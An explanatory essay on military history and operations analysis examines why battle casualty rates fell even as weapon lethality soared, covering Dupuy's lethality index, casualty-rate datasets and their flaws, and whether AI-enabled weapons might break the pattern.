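# Why deadlier weapons did not make battles proportionally deadlier, and whether AI changes that

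## What is the puzzle?

The lethality of a weapon is its capacity to kill or injure people. It has grown enormously since about 1600, when firearms took over from pikes, swords and bows on European battlefields, as muskets gave way to rifles, machine guns, high-explosive shells and bombers. Yet an army in the Second World War typically lost a smaller share of its men per day of fighting than an army in the Thirty Years' War did. Historians and operations analysts (people who study combat statistically) have tried to explain this since the 1960s. The explanation matters again because armies are building artificial intelligence into their weapons, and nobody knows whether this pattern will hold.

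*Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) reports that among troops exposed to enemy fire, the share hit on each day of fighting had fallen for four hundred years, with some bumps, even though weapons had improved greatly. Dupuy and colleagues score a First World War machine gun about eighty times as high as an eighteenth-century flintlock. They thought it natural, but wrong, to assume that losses would rise roughly in proportion to such improvements.

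The claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that losses failed to keep pace with firepower, which would hold even if the early figures were badly off, as they may well be. Dupuy and colleagues chose 1600 as a starting point partly because records improve around then, but they warn that the data did not suddenly go from bad to good in that year. The strong version is that the loss rate fell, and the size and timing of that fall depend a good deal on the early figures. Christopher Lawrence, in a 1996 article that The Dupuy Institute has republished, found a somewhat different curve from Dupuy's, roughly level until the Napoleonic Wars and falling after them.

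Wars with better records show the same thing on a smaller scale. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2019) reproduces a 1987 passage in which Dupuy compared the 1973 Arab-Israeli War with the intensive battles of the Second World War. Loss rates for men and tanks were similar, even though weapons had improved for three decades, and casualty rates in both were lower than in the First World War.

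### Dupuy's short answer

Trevor Dupuy (1916–1995) was an American artillery officer who became a historian. He commanded American, Chinese and British guns in Burma during the Second World War, taught military science at Harvard, retired from the army in 1958 and founded the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization in 1962, according to his obituary in Perspectives' *In Memoriam* (1995). A US Army contract led to the organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a survey of weapons and tactics from the fourth century BC to the Korean War. Most of Dupuy's later work on the subject grew out of this survey.

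Dupuy's answer, as the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* (2018) explains, was that soldiers and commanders changed their tactics as weapons grew deadlier, and these changes cancelled the gain in lethality. Woodford's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) quotes a 1989 paper in which Dupuy traced the habit of spreading out to fear. He argued that soldiers in the seventeenth century began to move apart without orders because they sensed that they were near the limit of what men could stand, and armies later made the practice official.

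According to the 1964 study, 21.3 of every 1,000 soldiers in the American Civil War died in action per year, compared with 12.0 for American troops in the First World War, even though weapons had become deadlier by then. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization attributed the difference to tactics that had adjusted to the weapons, with dispersion as a major factor. This evidence is only suggestive. An annual death rate also depends on how many days a year soldiers fight, so it cannot by itself show how deadly a day of battle was.

 

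The same study includes what may be a better illustration, a case in which troops did not adjust and deadly weapons did produce enormous losses. On the first day of the Somme in 1916, British infantry advanced upright in carefully straightened lines, and by evening the army had lost 60,000 men killed, wounded or captured. One division lost 218 of its 300 officers and 5,274 of its 8,500 men in two hours.

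Dupuy's explanation still rests largely on two trends that ran in opposite directions. But medicine, the length of battles and the size of armies also changed over the same centuries, and any of them can affect the figures.

### What the terms mean

Theoretical lethality is the harm a weapon could do in a given time if targets were always present and packed together. In his paper for *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, Dupuy imagined an hour of firing at massed men who each took up four square feet. Real enemies don't stand that close together, so theoretical lethality is an upper limit. Realised lethality is the harm a weapon does in actual fighting, which Dupuy measured as casualties per weapon per day of battle. The tank of 1916, for example, was fairly lethal in theory, but its first crews achieved little with it.

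Realised lethality is hard to attribute to any one weapon. Dupuy admitted that nobody knows how many men at Austerlitz fell to cannon and how many to muskets, bayonets or lances. The losses of a whole force are easier to establish, so the argument usually relies on those. The word "lethality" is also confusing, since military surgeons use it for the chance that a wounded person dies. Hinck, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found in *On Lethality* that the US military's joint dictionary uses "lethal" and "lethality" 16 times and defines neither.

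A casualty is a soldier lost to a unit, whether or not the soldier died. Dupuy's 1964 count included everyone present at the start of a battle and absent at the end because of death, serious wounds, capture or going missing. Other counts leave out prisoners and the missing. Under the American rules that Dupuy and colleagues describe, "killed in action" covers only soldiers who die before they receive medical treatment. A soldier who reaches an aid station alive and dies there is still recorded as wounded. Losses from disease and accidents are counted separately.

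The daily loss rate is the percentage of the force present that becomes casualties in a day. Deaths per casualty is the share of casualties who die. One can be high while the other is low. In the First World War, poison gas put many men out of action but killed a much smaller share of its casualties than bullets and shells did.

Dispersion means spreading soldiers over more ground. Dupuy measured it by area per soldier. Lawrence preferred soldiers per kilometre of front, because the left and right ends of a unit are easier to find in the records than its depth. Cover stops fire, and concealment keeps soldiers from being seen. A stone wall can provide both, while a hedge provides mostly concealment. Lawrence explains in an article reprinted by The Dupuy Institute that cover and concealment depend on dispersion, because a soldier who must stand shoulder to shoulder with others cannot choose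 where to shelter. An adaptive offset is any change of this kind, in behaviour or organisation, that cancels some or all of a weapon's added lethality.

### One battle, many rates

Suppose a force of 10,000, including 2,000 front-line infantry, fights for three days and does no other fighting that month. It suffers 300 casualties, of whom 75 die. The front-line infantry take 240 of the 300 casualties.

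| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Losses over the whole battle | 300 ÷ 10,000 | 3% |
| Daily loss rate | 300 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 3 | 1% a day |
| Daily death rate | 75 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 3 | 0.25% a day |
| Deaths per casualty | 75 ÷ 300 | 25% |
| Daily loss rate of the infantry | 240 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 3 | 4% a day |
| Daily loss rate over a 30-day month | 300 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 30 | 0.1% a day |

Even when every count is accurate, the daily loss rate alone varies fortyfold, from 0.1% to 4%. Different definitions of a casualty widen that range further. If an analyst excludes 60 unhurt prisoners from the 300 casualties, the daily loss rate for the whole force drops to 0.8% and the share of casualties who died rises to about 31%.

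Dupuy and colleagues insist on comparing loss rates only between forces of similar size over similar periods. Small units have higher loss rates than large ones, because a large force includes many people who are not in contact with the enemy. A division's loss rate is higher over an engagement of a few days than over a campaign, because a campaign includes time in reserve. Comparing a battalion's worst day in one war with an army's average day in another could therefore make weapons seem far more or less deadly than they were.

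Better medicine can reduce battle deaths even when the enemy's weapons hit just as many people. If better surgeons had saved 45 of the 75 dead, deaths per casualty would have fallen from 25% to 10%, but the daily loss rate would still have been 1%. A fall in battle deaths is therefore not, on its own, evidence that dispersion or cover worked.

### Why wars can still kill more people

A falling daily loss rate is compatible with far bloodier wars. For soldiers who die from enemy action, the arithmetic is roughly:

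battle deaths = average force × daily loss rate × days of fighting × deaths per casualty

In the invented battle, that gives 10,000 × 1% × 3 × 25%, or 75 deaths. An army of 50,000 that loses 5% a day, fights for only two days in an entire war and sees a quarter of its casualties die would have 1,250 dead. A later army might keep two million soldiers in the field through constant replacement, lose only 0.1% a day, fight for 300 days and see a fifth of its casualties die. It would have 120,000 dead, nearly a hundred times as many, even though its daily loss rate is fifty times lower.

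A war's death toll also includes civilians and soldiers who die of disease, but a battlefield loss rate counts neither. World totals also depend on how many countries are fighting at once. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on the Offense Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of the English Civil War, which by a rough estimate killed 4.5% of the population but added little to global deaths. The world wars involved so many states that a lower death rate in each could still produce a much larger total. Helmbold (1996), in the US Army research paper *Personnel Attrition Rates in Historical Land Combat Operations*, accordingly treated the losses of national populations, armed forces and fighting units as separate subjects.

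Dupuy's finding concerns only the risk to a soldier on a day of battle, so it does not support the idea that war as a whole has become safer.

### Why AI reopens the question

If soldiers offset earlier increases in firepower by making themselves harder to hit, the obvious forecast is that they will do so again. In 2018 the Dupuy Institute asked whether robotics and artificial intelligence might form the basis of a decisive new way of fighting, and answered "Maybe". Judging by Dupuy's record, it seemed likelier that human ingenuity would again counterbalance the new weapons. Battles might well still be indecisive and bring heavy losses.

 

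That forecast deserves some weight, but it extrapolates from a particular kind of adaptation. Soldiers spread out so that each shell hits fewer of them, and hide so that gunners have to guess where they are. A machine that could find soldiers one at a time, and was cheap enough to use against each one, would weaken both protections. A writer in Small Wars Journal raises this possibility for Ukraine, where reported drone kills stayed high in late 2025 after Russian forces had dispersed, but concedes that the data are too coarse to prove it. Dupuy made an exception for nuclear weapons, so he did not regard the pattern as a law.

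AI could also help the people under attack. Better sensors might help a drone find a hidden rifleman, but they might also help him detect the drone. *Swords and Shields*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, points out that designers can add autonomy to almost any weapon or platform, so its net effect on attack and defence depends on the application and the system's reliability.

Fear is the other part of Dupuy's account that may not apply to robots. They do not feel it, and an army can accept losing them, which led The Dupuy Institute to suggest that cheap swarms might bring massed forces back to the battlefield. It is unclear how that would affect human losses, which could rise on the side that faces the swarm and fall on the side that sends machines in place of soldiers.

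## How much deadlier did weapons become?

Dupuy needed a measure of firepower to argue that it had grown faster than losses, and he built one for the 1964 study. The US Army's Advanced Tactics Project had asked the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) where the great advances in weapons came from, how long armies took to use them well and whether they changed the balance of power. It also asked for numbers on the growth in lethality, if HERO could find any, and suggested measuring it by casualty rates, fighting ranges or dispersion.

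The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) scored the weapons themselves in its *Final Report on Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), because casualties depend so heavily on how both sides fight. It also distinguished lethality from combat effectiveness, which it defined as the probability of getting a desired result in battle. The report illustrates the difference with two German campaigns. In 1940 Germany overran France and the Low Countries in six weeks, leaving about 120,000 Allied dead. Its 1918 offensives failed, although they killed, wounded or captured 418,374 British soldiers.

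HERO delivered its report on 15 October 1964, only about seven weeks after the Army signed the contract. Drawing on 58 papers by historians, retired officers and scientists, it identified 18 major advances in lethality, meaning weapons that changed the nature of warfare. The list therefore included the Maxim machine gun but not the better machine guns that followed. Four of the 18 are muscle-powered: the Macedonian pike, the Roman short sword, the English longbow and the Mongol bow. Four more are gunpowder weapons, from the first cannon to the flintlock with bayonet. The other ten all appeared within a century, from the conical rifle bullet in 1849 to the atomic bomb in 1945. As an example of the pace, an artillery shell in the American Civil War broke into two to five fragments, whereas a light high-explosive shell produced more than 1,000 lethal fragments twenty feet from the burst.

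### How the index works

The Army supplied the definition of lethality, as the Dupuy Institute points out, and it already named range, rate of fire, accuracy, radius of effects and mobility. Dupuy turned these into numbers and added some factors of his own. For a simple weapon, the Theoretical Lethality Index is a product of six terms:

score = strikes per hour × targets per strike × relative effect × range factor × accuracy × reliability

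Strikes per hour means effective strikes under ideal conditions. Dupuy chose an hour partly to account for sustained fire, and partly because he assumed that fighters in important battles have averaged about an hour a day of direct involvement. He allowed for fouling and overheating. A flintlock could in theory fire 180 times an hour, but cleaning it and changing flints reduced that to about 110.

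Dupuy counted one target per strike for a sword, arrow or bullet. For an exploding shell, he divided the area of the burst by the four square feet he allotted to each man. For solid shot, he assumed one man per pound of iron, so a 12-pound ball would strike down twelve men in a file.

Relative effect is the chance that a hit puts someone out of action. Dupuy set it at 0.2 for a sword stroke, 0.7 for a flintlock ball and 1 for a shell. Accuracy is the chance that an aimed shot hits at typical battle range, leaving aside the soldier's nerves and training. Reliability allows for misfires and duds.

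Range matters because a musketeer can shoot a swordsman before the swordsman gets close enough to strike, and because everyone within range has to take precautions. Dupuy used this formula:

range factor = 1 + √(effective range in thousands of yards)

A sword scores 1, a musket with a range of 100 yards scores 1.316, and a gun with a range of 8,000 yards scores 3.83. The gun has 80 times the musket's range but less than three times its score.

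Here are two weapons worked through in full, an eighteenth-century flintlock and the French 75mm field gun of the First World War.

| Factor | Flintlock | French 75mm gun |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per hour | 110 | 150 |
| Targets per strike | 1 | 2,700 sq ft ÷ 4 = 675 |
| Relative effect | 0.7 | 1 |
| Range factor | 1 + √0.1 = 1.316 | 1 + √8 = 3.83 |
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.95 |
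| Score printed in the study | 47 | 340,000 |

The factors actually multiply out to about 49 and 350,000. Slips of 3% hardly matter on a scale this long.

For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of all the weapons the machine carried and multiplied the sum by the square root of its speed in miles per hour. He then added a bonus for surviving hits, equal to the score of the most powerful weapon that had no better than an even chance of knocking the machine out with one hit. A medium tank of the Second World War carried a machine gun (17,900) and a three-inch gun (340,000), for a total of 357,900. Multiplying by √30 for speed and adding a bonus of 340,000 gives about 2.3 million. The study's published figure is 2,203,000, apparently because of an addition error.

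| Weapon | Theoretical Lethality Index |
|---|---|
| Sword, pike and other hand weapons | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| 17th-century musket | 19 |
| 18th-century flintlock | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle with conical bullet | 154 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,700 |
| 18th-century 12-pounder cannon | 3,970 |
| French 75mm gun | 340,000 |
| American 105mm howitzer | 644,000 |
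| Second World War medium tank | 2,203,000 |

HERO was surprised that the 105mm howitzer scored higher than both smaller, faster-firing guns and larger ones, and it commissioned a separate paper on how the Army had come to adopt the howitzer.

### Scores for whole armies

To compare periods, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization worked out which weapons a typical force of 100,000 men had and added up their scores. For the two world wars, it used American corps.

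| Force of 100,000 | Main weapons | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 56,700 infantry muskets, 350 cannon, 30,000 cavalry | 5.5 million |
| American Civil War | 72,540 infantry rifles, 300 cannon, 13,400 cavalry | 14.3 million |
| First World War | 45,000 rifles, 4,000 machine guns, 400 artillery pieces, 100 tanks | 232.8 million |
| Second World War | 30,738 rifles, 5,694 machine guns, 537 artillery pieces, 265 tanks, 50 fighter-bombers | 1,280.5 million |

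The total rises about 233-fold from first to last. The biggest increase, about sixteenfold, comes between the Civil War and the First World War, when machine guns and high explosive arrived.

The last step, from 232.8 million to 1,280.5 million, is much less reliable. By the study's own scores, the 265 tanks supply nearly half of the final total and the 30,738 rifles less than 2%. About half of the total comes from the terms for speed and toughness, which Dupuy applied only to tanks and aircraft. He thought mobility was perhaps the hardest factor to handle and admitted that taking the square root of speed was arbitrary. One odd result is that a fighter-bomber is scored as if its eight machine guns fired at their full hourly rate, and its whole score is then multiplied by twenty because it flies at 400 miles an hour. Without the terms for speed and toughness, the rise since Napoleon would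 be closer to 120-fold.

In *Models, Data, and War*, a RAND report for the US Air Force, Stockfisch (1975) examined the firepower scores then common in American combat models. He concluded that nobody had a sound basis for weighting infantry, armour, artillery and aircraft against one another. The ballistics data behind the scores contained major uncertainties, and there was almost no hard data from operational tests. He thought better data would not fix the method, because the weighting problem would remain. HERO's totals have the same problem, since they treat one tank as worth about 2,800 riflemen.

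### Guesses and omissions

Dupuy openly acknowledged how much he had guessed. He chose the constant in the range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively" and set aside a more complicated logarithmic formula that also looked plausible. He assumed that one sword stroke in five would disable an opponent and noted that his accuracy figure for the javelin might be too high.

Errors in most of these guesses would matter little. Accuracy and reliability range from 0.6 to 1 across the weapons in the table, so even a bad error would change a score by only a fraction of its value, while the scores span five orders of magnitude. The guesses matter much more among early weapons, whose scores are close together. The index rates the seventeenth-century musket slightly below a sword and well below the longbow. It ignores training, though HERO noted that archers had to practise from childhood to use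 a longbow well.

The omissions are more serious. Dupuy deliberately ignored ammunition supply, so his score for a Second World War machine gun assumes that it fires 20,000 rounds in an hour. A wargamer commenting on the Dupuy Institute's *What Is The Relationship Between Rate of Fire and Military Effectiveness?* (2016) calculated that a twentieth-century infantryman firing at the official rapid rate would empty his pouches in five minutes or less. Infantry evidently spend most of a battle not shooting, since, according to the same commenter, they have seldom carried more than five minutes' worth of ammunition, whether arrows or musket balls.

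The measure also ignores detection, so a weapon's score doesn't rise if it helps its crew find the enemy or fall if the enemy hides. It makes no allowance for fear, which Dupuy later called the most important characteristic of combat. Dupuy considered a deduction for "overkill", meaning fragments that strike bare earth or hit the same man twice. He thought this waste was enormous and growing, but he left the deduction out because he wanted to measure what a weapon could do, not how efficiently it did it.

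### What happens if the men are not packed together

The study includes a rough check on the index, Dupuy's estimates of how many casualties each type of weapon actually caused per day of battle. A Napoleonic 12-pounder caused 23.6, a French 75mm gun in the First World War about 28, and a 105mm howitzer in the Second World War 20.1. The howitzer scores about 160 times as high as the 12-pounder on the index, yet it caused slightly fewer casualties. The pattern is similar for small arms, with each flintlock causing 0.139 casualties a day and each Second World War rifle 0.088.

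These estimates are crude. Dupuy assumed that blades caused 30% of wounds in Napoleonic battles and split the rest evenly between cannon and muskets. He based his estimates for the world wars on a few of the worst days of a single American army. The results also depend on how armies used their guns. For example, his figure for a 12-pounder drops to 3.3 in the Civil War, when longer-ranged rifles kept the two sides further apart. Still, bad records are unlikely to account for a factor of 160.

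Much of that factor comes from Dupuy's assumption that each man occupies four square feet. The French 75mm gun outscores the flintlock by about 7,200 to one, and a factor of 675 comes from the number of men he placed under each burst. All the other factors together multiply the score less than elevenfold. If the men spread out to one per 2,700 square feet, each burst would catch only one of them, and the gun's score would fall from 340,000 to about 520, which is lower than a magazine rifle's. The flintlock's score would stay at 47, because a musket ball hits only one man however close together the men stand.

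Even before troops dispersed, they offered fewer targets than Dupuy's imaginary crowd. Napoleonic infantry stood shoulder to shoulder in lines two or three men deep. If the burst is roughly circular and each man takes up two feet of front, a 75mm shell landing on a three-deep line would catch about 90 men, rather than the index's 675. The index therefore overstates the shell's effect more than sevenfold even against a musket-era formation.

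Any comparison of the index with actual losses is therefore bound to show a huge gap and to find that dispersion accounts for much of it. The 233-fold rise does not measure how many casualties tactics prevented.

The assumption is useful because comparing a shell with a bullet requires some fixed density of targets, though any choice will be artificial. Askey (2014), in *Methodology for Calculating a Weapon System’s or Database Unit’s OCPC*, adapted a later version of Dupuy's method to the weapons of 1941 and assumed one person per square metre. He called this standard unrealistic but kept it for comparison.

 

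Dupuy's scores for muskets, rifles and machine guns do not depend on the packing assumption, and they also rose sharply. The infantry muskets of the Napoleonic force total about 2.7 million on the index, while the rifles and machine guns of the Second World War corps total about 126 million, a rise of nearly fiftyfold. If the machine guns delivered only a tenth of the fire that Dupuy credited to them, the rise would still be about thirteenfold. Even that figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that every shot has a visible target and that ammunition is plentiful. But the weak version of Dupuy's claim, that losses failed to keep pace with firepower, requires only a substantial improvement in weapons, not a factor of 233. The strong version, that daily loss rates fell, rests on casualty records and does not use the index.

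### Later versions

Dupuy later divided the theoretical score by a dispersion factor for the historical period, and called the result the Operational Lethality Index. This makes a howitzer of 1944 easier to compare with a cannon of 1805, because each is scored against troops spaced as they were in its own time. It does less to improve comparisons between weapons of the same period. Dividing the rifle and howitzer scores by the same factor leaves the howitzer more than 800 times as lethal as the rifle, even though spreading out protects soldiers more from shell bursts than from aimed bullets. Some reduction for the rifle is still reasonable, because scattered soldiers are harder to find.

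Other revisions dealt with rates of fire and range. According to Askey, Dupuy's later model credited a ground machine gun with four minutes of continuous fire per hour, and an aircraft machine gun with two. A ground gun that fires 500 rounds a minute would therefore get 2,000 strikes an hour, compared with the 20,000 in the 1964 study. For anti-tank and anti-aircraft guns, Askey replaced range with a term based on muzzle velocity and calibre, because "effective range" had no single meaning for them. The German 88mm gun, for example, could reach 14,815 metres as field artillery, 8,000 against aircraft and 3,000 against tanks.

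Even the estimated area of a shell burst changed between versions. HERO put it at 2,700 square feet, or about 250 square metres, for the French 75mm shell. The table that Askey took from Dupuy's later work implies about 620 square metres for a shell of the same calibre.

Taylor (1997), in *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models*, defended the method on different grounds. Dupuy knew that his scores were arbitrary, Taylor wrote, but thought this would matter less if he applied them consistently to historical battles and fitted the rest of his model to the results. Dupuy also capped the contribution of some weapons, so that a force in the model could not, for instance, replace all its artillery with aircraft or get full value from anti-tank guns when the enemy had no tanks. Taylor warned modellers against using Dupuy's casualty curves with scores from another system.

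That defence works best for comparing two sides in one battle. Both sides get the same dispersion factor, as Taylor noted, so it cancels out when an analyst divides one side's strength by the other's. The factor does not cancel in a comparison across centuries, so the accuracy of the result depends directly on the accuracy of the troop spacing estimates for each period.

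## What happened to casualty rates?

The claim that a day of battle became less dangerous depends on counts of dead and wounded soldiers, some much better than others. The oldest and weakest evidence is a table in HERO's 1964 study. Nearly all of its data comes from Gaston Bodart, who compiled battle losses in the early twentieth century. The table's percentages are losses over a whole battle, however long it lasted.

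| Period | Victors killed and wounded | Defeated killed and wounded | Defeated taken prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 10% | 40% | few |
| Thirty Years' War | 15% | 30% | 10–15% |
| Wars of Louis XIV | 11% | 23% | 12–20% |
| Wars of Frederick the Great | 11% | 17% | 12–20% |
| French Revolutionary Wars | 9% | 16% | 5–20% |
| Napoleonic Wars | 15% | 20% | 5–20% |

Later wars have a single figure each: 14% for the American Civil War, 13.5% for the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78, 14% for the Russo-Japanese War, 20.5% for the First World War and 18% for the Second.

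The two world war figures measure something different from the rest, so the series does not show that battle was about as deadly in 1944 as in 1812. Both are losses in a single day among heavily engaged units of one American army, at the height of the Meuse-Argonne offensive in October 1918 and of the Normandy fighting in July 1944, and such rates lasted for one to three days. Every other figure describes whole armies, including the regiments that had a fairly quiet battle. HERO acknowledged that the comparison was doubtful, and the two figures are best left out of any trend.

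Victors' losses show no trend between the sixteenth century and Napoleon. The early decline occurred entirely among defeated armies, where more men became prisoners as fewer were killed or wounded. HERO suggested that hand-to-hand fighting and the difficulty of escape had caused heavy losses among defeated armies in the earlier period. Counting prisoners, a defeated army lost 40–45% of its men in the Thirty Years' War and 25–40% in the Napoleonic Wars, a much smaller decline than in dead and wounded alone. Part of the early decline may therefore reflect what happened to soldiers after their side had lost, rather than how they coped with muskets and cannon.

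### Dupuy's falling curve

By 1986 Dupuy had a curve of daily losses running from 1600 to 1973. Dupuy and colleagues put daily losses at 15% for winners and 30% for losers around 1630, 9% and 16% around 1795, 15% and 20% around 1812, and 8% and 15% around 1848. The first three pairs also appear in the 1964 table, as losses per battle. Relabelling them as daily rates introduces little error where a battle lasted one day, but the early part of the curve adds almost nothing to Bodart's figures.

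The twentieth-century figures are far lower. Dupuy and colleagues estimate that American, British and French forces lost about 4% a day when engaged in the First World War, and 1.1% or 1.2% in the Second. German losses fell from 3% to 2%, and Russian losses from 6% to 3.5%.

Dupuy thought two periods interrupted the decline. He attributed the rise under Napoleon to enemies who had learned Napoleon's methods, and to a drop in the quality of the French army that pushed him towards mass attacks. He attributed a second rise, between 1861 and 1871, to the conical bullet, which extended a rifleman's effective range from under 200 metres to more than 1,000.

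Dupuy's own numbers don't support the 1986 handbook's claim that "all casualty rates doubled" when this bullet arrived. In 1964 he had found that the average casualty rate was almost exactly the same in Civil War battles as in Napoleonic ones. The rate did rise between the Mexican-American War of the 1840s and the Civil War, but only from about 8% to 13%.

### Lawrence's recount

A better test came from a database of individual battles that HERO had built for the US Army in 1984. Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, used 605 engagements from a revised version. He first tried sorting them by year, which scattered the data, and by century, which was too coarse, so he sorted them into 14 groups of wars and calculated the percentage of troops lost per day in each.

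In Dupuy's graph, the casualty rate was roughly level from the 1600s to the early 1800s. It fell steadily from the Napoleonic Wars to the Arab-Israeli wars, when it seemed to level off at a much lower rate. Lawrence found perhaps a slight decrease after the mid-1700s, but it was much smaller than the long decline in Dupuy's graph.

Lawrence's findings contradict Dupuy's in two places. Dupuy reported that losses fell for two centuries before Napoleon, but Lawrence did not find this decline. Dupuy also reported that losses rose in the American Civil War because of the new bullet, whereas Lawrence found that soldiers in that war became casualties more slowly than Napoleon's had, although they stood about as close together. The second disagreement matters more for the theory because it suggests that something besides spacing was already protecting soldiers by the 1860s.

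Neither man had much data on battles before 1800. Dupuy and colleagues describe a HERO analysis of 595 battles that includes only 47 from the seventeenth century and 65 from the eighteenth, compared with 162 from the six years after 1939. Lawrence also noticed that attackers in his earliest battles had smaller armies than defenders on average, and suspected that this was due to which battles happened to be in the database.

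*Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, is a similar study that uses a list of 660 battles from the Army's Center for Army Analysis. Yigit grouped 552 of them into 17 campaigns and averaged the daily casualty rates.

| Period | Attackers' daily loss | Defenders' daily loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1620–1695 | 18.1% | 26.3% |
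| 1695–1805 | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| 1805–1870 | 7.3% | 14.9% |
| 1871–1920 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 1920–1973 | 1.4% | 4.4% |

These averages fall throughout, as Dupuy's do, except that defenders' losses did not change between the second and third periods. However, they are not independent evidence. The list probably comes from the same HERO collection that Lawrence used, so the two analysts were in effect grouping many of the same battles differently. Their disagreement about the years before 1800 shows how much the early trend depends on the grouping.

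Another problem with the thesis is that Yigit defines casualties as those killed in battle but almost certainly counted the wounded and missing as well. His rates for the 1973 Arab-Israeli War are 1.3% for attackers and 2.2% for defenders. Dupuy's rates for the same war, which include the wounded and missing, are 1.5% to 2.5%. If Yigit had counted only the dead, his rates should be several times lower than Dupuy's.

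### Have rates risen since 1945?

The best records are from the Second World War, and the most careful work on them was done for the Pentagon. In the 1980s, Pentagon officials suspected that their casualty forecasts for a war in Europe were too low. Some NATO allies had quite different estimates, and the Army's main simulation left out or mishandled major categories of casualties. The officials asked the Logistics Management Institute, a research organisation, to judge whether the forecasts were reasonable.

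*Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns* (Kuhn, 1992) summarises the four years of research that followed. Kuhn's team went back to unit records in Washington, London and Germany. They assembled 8,297 division-days (one division's losses on one day) for American forces on the Western Front alone. They added four years of German records, mostly in ten-day blocks, covering more than 270 divisions.

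Kuhn compared forces of the same size, over the same length of time, in the same kind of operation. He compared 37 battles from the Arab-Israeli wars, each involving one division on one day, with 122 American division-days from the Second World War that he judged comparable. He also compared 139 mock battles at the US Army's National Training Center, where American battalions faced units fighting in the Soviet style, with 51 real battalion-days from that war.

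The differences were negligible in both comparisons. Kuhn could check the Korean War only informally, because the Army had thrown away its daily unit records around 1980. Losses there were never higher than in comparable Second World War fighting and were usually much lower. Kuhn concluded that casualty rates had not risen significantly since 1945. He saw strong signs that they had fallen, but did not pursue this because the forecasts he was checking were already higher than any of the evidence supported.

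Kuhn's results depend a good deal on his judgement of which days were comparable, and his data from training exercises don't include real deaths. He also took his Middle Eastern data from Dupuy. But his Second World War data come from original unit records and are far more detailed than anything available for earlier wars.

In *Ground Forces Battle Casualty Rate Patterns*, the first volume from the same project, Kuhn (1989) estimates that casualty rates fell by "a full magnitude", or about tenfold, over 400 years. The volume reprints Dupuy's curve, which seems to be the source of the estimate, so his figure should not count as independent support for the long-term decline.

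### Larger forces lose smaller shares

The size of a force strongly affects its loss rate. Theodore Ayrault Dodge, an American historian of the great commanders, was apparently the first to notice this. The 1964 study reproduces his averages for hard-fought battles between 1630 and 1811, and the 1986 handbook has a similar list for American forces in the Second World War.

| Force | Share lost |
|---|---|
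| **Per battle, 1630–1811** | |
| 8,000–9,000 men | 18% |
| 20,000–30,000 men | 15% |
| 60,000–100,000 men | 12% |
| Over 130,000 men | 10% |
| **Per day of engagement, Second World War** | |
| Company (200 men) | 21% (estimate) |
| Battalion (800) | 9.5% |
| Brigade (3,000) | 2.6% |
| Division (15,000) | 1.0% |
| Corps (90,000) | 0.4% |
| Army (250,000) | 0.3% |

Having more people in the rear is only part of the reason. Dupuy and colleagues add that large forces act slowly, so fewer of their soldiers come under fire on a given day, and those who do are slower to fire back. The handbook treats the intensity of small-unit fighting as the main cause and the extra support troops as a minor one.

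A Second World War company in action therefore lost about as large a share of its men in a day as a defeated Napoleonic army did. Because a company is much smaller than an army, comparing those two figures directly would hide the change over those 130 years. Ignoring size can also make weapons or tactics appear to have reduced losses when armies had only grown. Armies grew a great deal between 1600 and 1815, and HERO criticised Bodart for ignoring this when he described a decline in losses. By Dodge's averages, an army's loss rate would fall from 18% to 12% if it grew from 8,500 men to 70,000, even with the same weapons and tactics.

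After 1815, differences in force size mostly hide part of the decline in casualty rates. The handbook's Civil War figures are for armies that averaged 50,000 to 68,000 men, while its Second World War figures are for divisions of about 14,000. The smaller divisions would be expected to lose a larger share of their men, but their loss rate was about a tenth of the armies' rate. The choice of unit can also easily change the result. American divisions in 1918 had 28,000 men, twice the usual number, and lost about 2% a day. Dupuy and colleagues use 4% for comparison, which is the rate for half a division.

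### What counts as a day of battle?

Until about 1900, it was fairly clear where a battle began and ended. Two armies with open flanks met, fought for one to three days and separated. Later armies fought for months along continuous fronts. Lawrence points out that the analysts who built the database had to decide where each modern battle began and ended. The First World War entries include many huge operations, while those from the Arab-Israeli wars are all fights between divisions or brigades. He considered percentage losses per day a useful comparison up to the end of the nineteenth century but less useful afterwards, which is a problem because the lowest rates all come from the later period.

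Long battles contain quiet days. Kuhn found that losses came in short bursts with pauses between them, and that the higher the rate, the sooner it subsided. Helmbold found that an American corps might have no casualties on up to a third of its days, depending on its sector and mission. On other days, its casualty rate typically ranged from 0.07% to 0.7%. The rate in short, intense battles was about 10%. Averaging over a month instead of using the worst day can therefore lower the measured rate tenfold by itself.

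Longer battles can also lower the daily casualty rate without reducing total losses. An army that loses 15% of its men has a daily rate of 15% if the battle lasts one day, but 1.5% if it lasts ten. The Second World War battles in Yigit's sample lasted 4.4 days on average. Dividing his average casualties by his average strengths gives losses over the whole battle of about 8% for attackers and 32% for defenders. The defenders' figure probably includes prisoners, and the sample contains some garrisons that were nearly wiped out. Even so, that figure is close to what a beaten army lost in the Thirty Years' War. By 1973 the equivalent figures were 2% and 3%, in battles that averaged two days.

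Prisoners can distort the rates too. Kuhn found that the wounded made up a steady 70–80% of casualties in armies on the offensive. When an attacker broke through and surrounded large parts of a defending force, the wounded fell below 20% of the defender's casualties, and most of the rest were missing or captured. The defender's casualty rate rose sharply, but mainly because soldiers had surrendered. Helmbold found that the winners of large engagements typically had about half the casualty rate of the losers, so a sample made up mostly of American victories will make the war look safer than it was.

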